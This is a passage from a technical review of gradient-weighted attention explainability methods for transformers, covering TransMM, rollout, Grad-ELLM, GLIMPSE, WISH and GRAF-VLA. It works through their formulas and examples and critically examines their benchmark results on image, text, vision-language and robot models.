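Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, removed LRP altogether. Their main purpose was to explain models with two inputs or with an encoder and a decoder, which need extra rules, but the rule for self-attention stands on its own. It puts the attention weight where the relevance used to be:

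$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\right)^+ .$$

(The bar now marks a gradient-weighted average, whereas in rollout it marked a plain one.) Later papers call this method TransMM or GAE.

The chain rule shows what the product measures. A head's result at position $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, so the gradient for one attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial o_i} .$$

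The gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is positive if adding more of token $j$'s value vector would raise the score, and near zero if the value vector is near zero. Multiplying this gradient by $\alpha_{ij}$ estimates how far the score would fall if $\alpha_{ij}$ were set to zero and all the other weights stayed the same. The estimate assumes the score is close to linear in $\alpha_{ij}$.

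Consider one row of the attention map, with two heads and two tokens:

| | Token one | Token two |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head 1: gradient | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Head 1: product | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Head 2: attention weight | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Head 2: gradient | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Head 2: product | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Mean attention | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.04 | 0.12 |

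Mean attention is higher for token one, but the gradient-weighted map gives token two three times as much weight as token one. This is because head 1's large attention weight on token one barely affects the class score, and head 2's attention weight on token one lowers it.

TransMM sets head 2's −0.12 to zero before averaging, so token one averages 0.04, all from head 1, and looks like weak support. Without that step, token one would average −0.02, meaning that on balance it slightly lowered the class score.

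To combine layers, TransMM starts with $R = I$ and applies one update per layer, working upward from the input:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R .$$

This is the same as multiplying the matrices $I + \bar{A}$ together. On a model with only self-attention, therefore, the sole difference between TransMM and Transformer Attribution is whether the gradient multiplies the attention weight or its relevance. For two layers, the result expands to

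$$R = I + \bar{A}^{(1)} + \bar{A}^{(2)} + \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)} .$$

The middle terms are the contributions of each layer alone, and the last, two-layer term covers information that moved between positions twice. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, but in TransMM the balance depends on the size of the gradients. Each entry of the two-layer term is a sum of one product for every intermediate token. With 200 tokens and entries of 0.01 throughout both maps, that sum is $200 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.02$, as much as the two one-layer terms together. With entries of 0.0001, it is only 0.000002, against 0.0002 for the one-layer terms, and the result is nearly a simple sum of the layers' maps. The ranking of tokens can therefore depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the predicted class, but it multiplies the one-layer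 terms by 10 and the two-layer term by 100. The scores need not add up to the logit or to any other fixed total.

### Testing the methods with and without LRP

Chefer and colleagues tested both methods on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They masked between 10 and 90 percent of each image's pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. These are the results, in percent, when each class-specific method explained the predicted class:

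| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 41.52 | 34.06 |
| LRP, carried to the input | 43.49 | 41.94 |
| LRP, read at the last attention layer | 50.49 | 19.64 |
| Transformer Attribution (with LRP) | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| TransMM (without LRP) | 54.61 | 17.32 |

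Removing LRP improved one score by 0.45 points and worsened the other by 0.29. The pattern was similar for the correct class, where TransMM scored 55.67 and 16.72 against 55.04 and 16.04.

Chefer and colleagues also put LRP back into TransMM on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. When they removed the least important image regions first, the area fell from 63.24 to 62.41. When they removed the most important regions first, it stayed at 51.10. The changes for text were less than half a point. They concluded that LRP was unnecessary, largely because of the programming effort it requires. TransMM needs only a few hooks that record attention maps and their gradients, whereas LRP needs a custom version of every layer.

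This decision is reasonable in practice, but it provides less evidence about which parts of a transformer matter. Both methods use the same gradients, which have already passed through all the feed-forward networks above a given attention map. The comparison therefore shows only that one particular form of LRP added little to the gradient. A form with different rules for normalization or matrix products might have done better, and the comparison did not test whether a method should score the feed-forward networks directly.

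An experiment in the first paper supports the idea that the gradient mattered more. When Chefer and colleagues kept the relevance but replaced the gradient with the attention weight, the scores worsened to 52.88 and 18.23. They also left out the product across layers and used a single attention layer instead. The layer nearest the output gave 52.43 and 18.01, a moderate loss, but a layer near the input gave 37.42 and 27.33.

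Two methods with average areas this close can still highlight different patches in the same photograph. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so it can't detect scores of the wrong size. Rollout ignores the class completely, yet it comes within about 1.5 points of TransMM when the test removes the least important pixels first. Many ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that finds the object will do fairly well on this test whether or not it finds the evidence for a particular class.

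Chefer and colleagues also tested the first method's maps as outlines of objects on 4,276 images with hand-drawn boundaries. The overlap between map and object was 61.95 percent for Transformer Attribution and 55.42 percent for rollout. This gap is larger, but it measures agreement with human outlines, and a model may well recognise a boat by the water around it.

### Which heads to average

*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution methods on BERT text classifiers by masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring the average fall in the model's confidence, where a larger fall is better. On short film reviews, TransMM scored 0.423, against 0.341 for a version of Grad-CAM, 0.337 for rollout and 0.336 for LRP. On pairs of duplicate questions, every method scored between 0.437 and 0.451, so that dataset hardly separated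 them.

Song and colleagues then restricted Transformer Attribution to heads whose largest attention weight usually linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, or usually fell at a fixed distance, such as on the next token. This raised the score on the film reviews to 0.438, and the modified method beat TransMM on all five datasets.

Song and colleagues took this as evidence that irrelevant heads distort the explanation. But the same number of randomly chosen heads scored 0.432 on the film reviews and beat TransMM on four of the five datasets. Most of the gain on the film reviews thus came from using fewer heads, and the grammatical selection added only a little. When they gradually restored the excluded heads, the score fell to about the level of TransMM. With every head restored, their formula is the same as Transformer Attribution's, so this is another case in which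 relevance and raw attention weights perform about equally well.

### Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on attention maps

Researchers have combined gradients with attention in other ways. Grad-CAM, originally a method for convolutional image networks, treats a layer as a stack of feature maps. It weights each map by the average gradient over that map and adds the results.

Grad-CAM doesn't work on the final vectors of a vision transformer because the classifier reads only the classification token's vector, so the gradients for all the patch vectors are zero. Chefer and colleagues instead applied it to the classification token's row in the last attention layer, treating each head as one feature map.

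Grad-CAM gives each head a single weight, its average gradient. In the two-head example above, these weights are 0.3 and −0.1. The weighted sum is $0.3 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ for token one and $0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.7 = -0.01$ for token two. Grad-CAM therefore favours token one, whereas TransMM favours token two, because averaging discards how the gradient differs between tokens. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did worse than raw attention in both directions. On film reviews, it sometimes highlighted evidence for the opposite verdict.

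Hao and colleagues (2021) applied Integrated Gradients to the attention weights. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, give the formula for one head as

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A_h) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A_h)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha .$$

The calculation scales the attention map from zero up to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way. TransMM takes the gradient only at the end of that path, so it assigns a near-zero score to a weight whose effect has already levelled off. According to Ouyang and colleagues, Hao and colleagues found that these scores identified the important heads better than raw attention weights did, particularly when choosing which heads to prune.

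Ouyang and colleagues object to using an attention map of zeros as the starting point, because the residual connections and the other heads remain active and so it does not represent a model with no information, as it should. The output at that point may already favour one class, and this bias may vary with the input. The scores still sum to the change in output from the starting point, but a positive score no longer means support for the class relative to a neutral state. They argue that careful model design can solve this by guaranteeing a neutral starting point. People building a small sensor model from scratch can do this, but it is of little use to anyone explaining an existing model.

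### Grad-ELLM and decoder-only language models

Most of these tests used image classifiers or BERT. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) adapted gradient-weighted attention to decoder-only language models, producing a separate heatmap for each generated token. It builds on Grad-ECLIP, a method for CLIP, which matches images with text.

Huang and Chan explain the logit of the next token. They write a transformer block as its input plus its attention output, and approximate the logit as a sum of contributions from the attention outputs of all the layers. The feed-forward network does not appear in this block equation at all. For one layer, the score of token $i$ is

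$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right),$$

where $v_{ic}$ is the $c$-th number in the token's value vector, $w_c$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the $c$-th number in the attention output, and $\lambda_i$ is a token weight. If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight, the chain rule above would make the expression in brackets equal to the attention weight times its gradient. So Grad-ELLM measures nearly the same quantity as TransMM. It differs in how it combines the layers, since it adds their heatmaps instead of multiplying matrices.

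Huang and Chan also changed the token weight. They found that the softmax made the heatmaps too sparse, so they replaced it with the raw query-key scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give softmax weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but rescaled weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Rescaling brings out tokens that resemble the attended one. However, the model used the softmax weights, so the product no longer estimates the effect of removing a connection.

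Huang and Chan evaluated the method with a test that randomly deletes tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros, with probabilities determined by the tokens' scores. They noticed that an earlier version of this test was unfair to sparse methods. On film reviews, an average of 80 words remained with random scores but only 20 with the gradient-based method DeepLIFT, so the two were compared on very different inputs. They correct this by raising every score to a power chosen so that the average equals a set target. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.04 become 0.8 and 0.2 when the target is 0.5. They repeat the test for targets between 0.05 and 0.95 and compute the area under the curve.

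Soft comprehensiveness measures how far the output moves when important tokens tend to disappear, relative to its movement when the whole input is blank. Soft sufficiency measures how much of that movement the model avoids when important tokens tend to stay. Higher is better for both. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, and the averages cover three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets:

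| Method | Llama, comprehensiveness | Llama, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |
| Raw attention | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.460 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |

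Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both Llama and Mistral, but the lead is fragile. On Llama it comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398 and random scores reached 1.888. A score above 1 means that removing some of the tokens changed the output more than removing all of them, which is a questionable basis for ranking a method higher. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scores 0.550, below raw attention at 0.567. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM beats random scores by only 0.021 on average and does worse than them on short film reviews (0.431 against 0.466).

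For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers to combine, from 1 to 32, that performed best on these same measures, which probably inflated the results somewhat. When they froze the attention maps at their original values during the test, Grad-ELLM lost its lead on Llama, scoring 0.500 on comprehensiveness against 0.532 for Value Zeroing, a much slower method that removes value vectors and observes the effect. In ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which depend on the exact order of the tokens, Grad-ELLM trailed raw attention on both models. Restoring the softmax weights improved both results on Llama, enough to pass raw attention on deletion but not on insertion.

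Grad-ELLM has a clearer advantage in speed. It took 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 6.45 for Integrated Gradients and 45.2 for Value Zeroing. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it had the best comprehensiveness (0.420 against 0.416 for raw attention) but lower sufficiency (0.593 against 0.619).

Grad-ELLM and TransMM rely on a gradient at a single point. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) argue that linear approximations miss much of what happens when a decoder-only model generates text. Their method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient for one input changes as another input changes.

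## Models with two inputs, or with an encoder and a decoder (2021 to 2026)

Rollout and Transformer Attribution both work on square attention maps, whose rows and columns stand for the same tokens. A model that answers questions about photographs may process the question and the image in two separate streams, which exchange information through co-attention. When the words attend to the image, the attention map has one row per word and one column per image region. With 10 words and 36 regions, the map is not square, so an identity matrix cannot be added to it to represent the residual connection. The map also shows only one step in how image information reaches a word. The information may arrive directly, through another word, or through a region that has already taken in information from its neighbours.

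A decoder that attends to an encoder has the same difficulty, since its cross-attention maps are rectangular too. TransMM's extra rules cover both cases.

### Four matrices instead of one

For a model with text tokens ($t$) and image tokens ($i$), TransMM keeps four running matrices. $R^{tt}$ holds the contribution of each original text token to each text position, and $R^{ii}$ does the same within the image. $R^{ti}$ has a row for each text token and a column for each image token, and holds what the words have drawn from the image. $R^{it}$ holds what the image regions have drawn from the words. Before the first attention layer each token contains only itself, so the starting values are

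$$R^{tt} = I, \qquad R^{ii} = I, \qquad R^{ti} = 0, \qquad R^{it} = 0 .$$

TransMM then works through the attention layers in order. For each one it computes $\bar{A}$, the gradient-weighted average over heads. When text tokens attend to one another, two matrices change:

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}.$$

The first rule is the one for ordinary self-attention. The second covers image information that passes from one word to another. If the word "dog" already contains information from a region of the photograph and the classification token then attends to "dog", the rule adds part of that region's contribution to "dog" to its contribution to the classification token.

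When text tokens attend to the image, the rules are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\,\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}.$$

In the first rule, $\bar{A}$ links words to regions, and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ traces each region back to the original image tokens it contains. The second rule accounts for text information that entered the image stream and then returned to the text. Swapping $t$ and $i$ gives the rules for the image stream. None of these rules includes the feed-forward networks, which affect the result only through the gradients.

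The transpose in the co-attention rule credits an original word with the image links of every position that the word has influenced. The self-attention rule instead adds to a position's row whatever that position receives from others. A row of $R^{ti}$ therefore combines links from positions the word has influenced with links from positions that have influenced it.

### Row normalization, and one co-attention step

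The bars on $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ mark a normalization. TransMM subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity back:

$$\hat{R} = R - I, \qquad \bar{R}_{mn} = \frac{\hat{R}_{mn}}{\sum_k \hat{R}_{mk}} + I_{mn}.$$

Chefer and colleagues added this step so that a token and its context would count equally. Without it, the context would count for very little, because gradients tend to make the entries of $\hat{R}$ small compared with the 1 for the token itself.

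Take one text token and two image patches. Suppose that earlier self-attention has produced

$$R^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.03 \\ 0.02 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \bar{R}^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.50 & 1.50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first patch's row of $\hat{R}$ is $(0.01, 0.03)$, which becomes $(0.25, 0.75)$ after division by its sum. For the single text token, any positive amount of self-attention divided by itself is 1, so $\bar{R}^{tt} = 2$. If the token's gradient-weighted attention to the patches is $\bar{A} = (0.4, 0.1)$, the update to $R^{ti}$ is

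$$2 \times (0.4,\; 0.1)\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.50 & 1.50 \end{pmatrix} = (1.1,\; 0.9).$$

The text token attended to the first patch four times as strongly as to the second, yet the two patches end up with nearly equal relevance. This happens because most of the first patch's context came from the second, and the normalization gives that context as much weight as the patch itself. Without normalization, and with $R^{tt} = 1.05$, the update would have been about $(0.43, 0.12)$.

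The normalization therefore sets the balance between a patch and its context at one to one without measuring it. The entries in the first row of $\hat{R}$ originally added up to 0.04, and the result would have been the same if they had added up to 4.

### Which rules apply to which model

Chefer and colleagues demonstrated the rules on three models. VisualBERT joins the question and the image regions into one sequence, so self-attention handles both. LXMERT processes them in two streams connected by co-attention. DETR is an object detector whose encoder processes image features. Each token in its decoder is a query that may produce one detected object, with a class and a bounding box.

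| Model | Rules needed | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | Self-attention rule, on one joint matrix | The classification token's row |
| LXMERT | All the rules, in both directions | The classification token's row of $R^{tt}$ for words and of $R^{ti}$ for image regions |
| DETR | Self-attention rules, plus the first co-attention rule | Row $j$ of the decoder-to-encoder matrix, for detected object $j$ |

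LXMERT's classification token is the first text token, so its row of $R^{ti}$ gives the relevance of each image token to the prediction. DETR needs only three matrices because its encoder never attends to its decoder.

### Tests on questions and on object outlines

For VisualBERT and LXMERT, Chefer and colleagues drew 10,000 random examples from the validation set of VQA, a collection of questions about images. They removed tokens from one input at a time, left the other input whole, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. These are the results for LXMERT, where higher is better when the least important tokens go first and lower is better when the most important go first:

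| Method | Image, least important first | Image, most important first | Text, least important first | Text, most important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| LRP at the last attention layer | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
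| TransMM | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |

TransMM scores best in every column, but the image scores are close. LXMERT can answer many questions without the image, so its accuracy stays well above zero even when every image region is removed. TransMM and Transformer Attribution almost tie on text because the classification token's row of $R^{tt}$ depends mostly on the self-attention rule they share. Only that rule applies to VisualBERT, and the two methods also performed similarly on it, though TransMM was clearly ahead when the test removed text.

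The competing methods were also at a disadvantage on the image tests. They had no rules for co-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted them by using only the last co-attention map. The comparison therefore mainly shows that accumulating all the co-attention maps works better than using the last one alone.

For DETR they turned heatmaps into object outlines. On the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, they kept every detection with a class probability above 50 percent, took its row of the relevance matrix, and applied an automatic threshold to separate object from background. They scored the outlines by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards outlines that match annotated objects:

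| Method | All reported sizes | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| LRP at the last attention layer | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Raw attention | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| Transformer Attribution | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| TransMM | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 |

The gap is large in relative terms, but the test was lenient. An outline normally counts as a match if its overlap with the true object, divided by their combined area, is at least 0.5. Chefer and colleagues lowered this threshold to 0.2 and did not report results for small objects because DETR's own boxes for them were too poor. They note that with a stricter threshold, the other methods did slightly better than chance and TransMM only two to three times better than chance. As with the object outlines used to test Transformer Attribution, a good match does not necessarily mean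 that the map is faithful.

Chefer and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without row normalization, DETR's average precision fell from 13.1 to 11.7. Without either of the context matrices in the co-attention rule, it fell to 11.5. On LXMERT, removing normalization worsened one image score from 63.24 to 62.49 and slightly improved the other, for which lower is better, from 51.10 to 50.60. Normalization therefore helped to outline objects in DETR but made little difference to identifying which image regions mattered to LXMERT. Chefer and colleagues suggest that context matters less in LXMERT because it receives only 36 regions, which a separate detector has already selected.

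### Source and prefix in machine translation

Translation models also have an encoder and a decoder, but their users often ask instead how much the model relies on the source sentence, and how much on the words it has already written, when it produces the next word. TransMM's scores have no fixed total, so comparing their sum over source tokens with their sum over previous target tokens would mean little.

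Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, had already answered this with LRP, whose conservation principle supplies the missing total. They start from the logit of the predicted word and pass its relevance down through the decoder. At each decoder layer, part of the relevance crosses into the encoder through cross-attention. They collect these portions and pass them down through the encoder to the source tokens. After rescaling the total to 1, they get

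$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

at every step $t$, where the prefix is the translation so far. For the first word there is no prefix, so the source share is 1.

Voita and colleagues trained English-to-French models on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens. During training, the source share first fell, then rose, then changed slowly.

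The most useful result concerns hallucination, in which a translation model produces fluent text unrelated to the source. When Voita and colleagues replaced the target prefix with part of an unrelated sentence, the source's share of the attribution fell sharply, even when the false prefix was a single token. The drop was smaller for a model trained with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations produced by the model. Ordinary training always supplies a correct prefix, so the model never learns to recover from a bad one.

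One experiment also serves as a check on the method. Replacing a tenth of the target words with random ones during training should make a model rely less on the prefix, and corrupting source words should make it rely less on the source. When the models were given unrelated prefixes, the measured shares moved in the expected direction in both cases. But Voita and colleagues did not test the scores by deleting tokens. They chose an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions after heatmaps from a version that included negative ones looked unreasonable to them. A different rule could change the split between source and prefix, though the shares would still sum to 1.

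### Measuring the balance with the residual connection

TransMM does not measure how much the model relied on the residual connection and how much on attention. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, estimate that balance. Their rule for self-attention is

$$R \leftarrow \alpha R + (1 - \alpha)\bar{A}R ,$$

where each row of $\bar{A}$ now sums to 1. To find $\alpha$, they compute Gradient×Input for the vectors that enter the attention block and for the vectors that leave it, drop the negative values, and average the first quantity's share of the total. If the entering vectors score 3 throughout and the attention output scores 1, $\alpha$ is 0.75.

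Huang and colleagues tested the rule on a model they built by adding layers on top of CLIP's image and text encoders, again using 10,000 VQA examples. Their method did better than TransMM when they removed text tokens and better than rollout when they removed image patches, but they claim no advantage over TransMM on images. On text, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 did worse than the estimated one, which supports measuring the balance. However, a single number for a whole layer still treats all its tokens alike.

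They also explained whole captions by averaging the heatmaps for the individual words. Weighting the words by their importance to the caption's quality was not significantly better than a plain average. How to combine word heatmaps became a more pressing question once vision-language models began to write several sentences at a time.

### Long answers and deep models

Many current vision-language models place the image tokens, the prompt and the answer in one sequence and process them with a decoder-only language model. Their attention matrices are square, so TransMM's simplest rule applies, as it did for VisualBERT. The new difficulties are the models' depth and answers that contain dozens of tokens, each with its own heatmap.

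Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, found that plain TransMM failed on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 32 billion parameters and about 64 layers. GLIMPSE keeps the product of attention and gradient but changes how heads, layers and answer tokens combine. Within a layer, it gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive. Layer $l$ then gets the weight

$$\alpha_l = \frac{g_l\, e^{\lambda l}}{\sum_k g_k\, e^{\lambda k}},$$

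where $g_l$ is the total size of the layer's gradients and $\lambda$ sets a preference for later layers. Finally, GLIMPSE adds up the image heatmaps of all the answer tokens, weighting each token by the model's confidence in it and by its relevance to the prompt. A token with probability 0.9 and prompt relevance 0.02 counts 3.6 times as much as one with 0.5 and 0.01.

Shen compared the heatmaps with ones that people had made for the same questions, using two measures. The first standardizes each heatmap and averages it over the 5 percent of locations where people looked most, so 1 means one standard deviation above the image's average. The second is a rank correlation. Shen also ran deletion and insertion tests on the image patches, measuring the model's confidence in its own answer. The last two columns give the areas for the top 30 percent of patches:

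| Method | Score where people looked | Rank correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| TransMM, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| TransMM, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
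| Human heatmaps | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

Most of GLIMPSE's success depends on its preference for later layers. When Shen removed it, the first score fell from 1.014 to −0.210, about the same as for plain TransMM. Shen used $\lambda = 0.2$, which would give the last 12 of 64 layers about 91 percent of the total weight if gradients were equally large in all layers. GLIMPSE therefore comes close to discarding the early layers, although it nominally covers every layer. Ignoring the model's confidence in each token lowered the score to 0.798, so weighting tokens by confidence helped here, unlike in the caption tests of Huang and colleagues.

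The human heatmaps did better than GLIMPSE on deletion and insertion, although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. An attribution computed from the model's internals should be able to do better than these heatmaps. Shen reports results for GLIMPSE with the settings that scored best in these experiments, which favours it somewhat over methods without such adjustments.

Earlier researchers had optimized a heatmap by perturbing the image. Its rank correlation with human attention was −0.20, and they concluded that vision-language models use different parts of an image than people do. Shen blames that result on their explanation method. The two results came from different models and possibly different questions, but they show that a conclusion about a model can easily depend on the choice of heatmap.

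TransMM does better in an independent test on a smaller model. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares several methods on Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters by greying out the eighth of the image that each method ranks highest and counting how many previously correct answers change. On questions about text in photographs, greying out TransMM's region changed 36.8 percent of the answers, against 18.8 percent for raw attention from its best layer, 9.5 percent for rollout and 8.2 percent for a random region. Occlusion, which greys out one square at a time and records the effect, reached 48.8 percent.

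*AnswerMap*'s method reached 53.4 percent without using the model's internals. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one strip at a time, and asks whether the strip contains what the question is about. Each square's score is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. The method's higher percentage may partly reflect that it measures whether a strip is sufficient by itself. Such a strip can score highly even when the rest of the image makes it unnecessary, whereas occlusion would give it a low score.

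### Choosing heads for each word

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, argue that gradient weighting can misstate how much each head contributes. Multiplying a weight by its gradient assumes that the head's other weights stay the same, but if a head can no longer attend to the image, the softmax hands its attention to the text. For a set $S$ of blocked image tokens, WISH estimates the resulting fall in the word's logit as

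$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in S} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in S} A_j},$$

where $A_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $G_j$ is its gradient, and $\bar{G}$ is the head's average gradient, weighted by attention. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between one image token and one text token, and both have a gradient of 0.4. The plain product gives the image token $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The corrected estimate is zero, because the text would support the word just as well.

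WISH scores each head on the image tokens that support the word being explained, keeps only the top heads, and combines their gradient maps. To explain "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. On six vision-language models, blocking the heads WISH selected affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria. However, Wahba and colleagues read the word's logit directly from the layer that contains the head, so the score omits whatever later layers do with the head's output.

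They also found that the heatmap for an article such as "a" often highlights the object whose name comes next. Shen similarly observed that function words often have clear heatmaps, and so kept them in GLIMPSE's combined heatmap. A method that discards these words would lose some of the evidence.

### Counting objects

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, used a variant of TransMM to investigate why vision-language models miscount. Their variant adds the identity matrix to each gradient-weighted map, divides every row by its sum, and multiplies together the maps from only the last few layers. These changes keep the scores from growing with depth and let the user choose how many layers to include.

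Sengupta and colleagues say they want attention that was useful for the prediction, but their formula keeps the positive gradients of the cross-entropy loss. That loss falls as the model becomes more confident in the token, so the formula as written would select attention that made the token less likely. The published version probably lacks a minus sign.

One study generated images with up to 50 shapes, varied one property at a time, such as the colour of the shapes or the pattern behind them, and measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with the shapes. On patterned backgrounds, naming the objects' colour in the prompt increased the overlap for Kimi-VL and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. It also reduced Qwen's average relative counting error from 0.638 to 0.205.

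Better overlap did not always come with more accurate counting. When the shapes had patterns, adding detail to the prompt kept the overlap above its starting level, but Qwen's error rose from 0.224 with a prompt that named only the colour to 0.324 with the most detailed prompt. The heatmaps behaved similarly for images with fewer than 10 shapes and more than 30, although the models made far larger errors on the crowded images. A heatmap of the model's evidence can therefore look right even when the model combines that evidence badly.

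Sengupta and colleagues then changed the attention directly. In the late layers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, they doubled attention to patches with objects and halved it elsewhere. Exact accuracy rose from 33 to 35 percent on the generated images and from 22 to 26 percent on real photographs. The same change slightly lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy on both sets of images. A separate segmentation model had located the objects, so this experiment does not test the heatmaps either.

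### Robots that refine their actions in steps

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's current state, and outputs movements. Many recent ones start with random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions over several steps. At each step, the action tokens attend to the image and instruction through cross-attention, so an attribution method must handle rectangular attention maps that change from step to step.

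One response is to average the attention maps, as *Look Where It Matters* (2026) does over all heads and over three refinement steps. It then applies plain rollout and uses the result to choose a crop of the camera image. As with any rollout map, a region can score high without having influenced the arm's movement.

Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, bring gradients back. They tested their method on Evo-1, in which 50 action tokens attend to 1,025 context tokens over 32 steps. The quantity they explain is the sum of the squared outputs over all the steps, which needs only one backward pass. GRAF-VLA follows three paths:

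- For the vision-language part, it multiplies relevance through the self-attention layers, with head and layer weights taken from GLIMPSE.
- For the action decoder, it computes a weighted sum of the cross-attention maps at each step and then averages over the steps.
- For the robot's state, which consists of eight numbers, it uses Gradient×Input.

GRAF-VLA then standardizes the scores from the first two paths and adds them, with a weight of 0.9 on the vision-language part and 0.1 on the action decoder. TransMM would instead multiply the decoder's cross-attention by the encoder's relevance matrix, which traces each token the decoder attends to back to the encoder's inputs. Adding the scores is simpler but loses that connection. A patch that made the robot move less would lower the sum of squared outputs, and GRAF-VLA sets such negative contributions to zero.

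Agrawal and colleagues tested the heatmaps by letting the simulated robot act on damaged images. At every new observation they hid the top-ranked patches, or hid everything else, and recorded how often the robot completed its task. They compared GRAF-VLA with random patches and with AGVP, a method for discarding unneeded image tokens that ranks them by raw attention. These are success rates in percent on two sets of simulated tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO:

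| Test | Random | AGVP, early layers | AGVP, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% visible (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% hidden (lower is better) | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% visible (higher is better) | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
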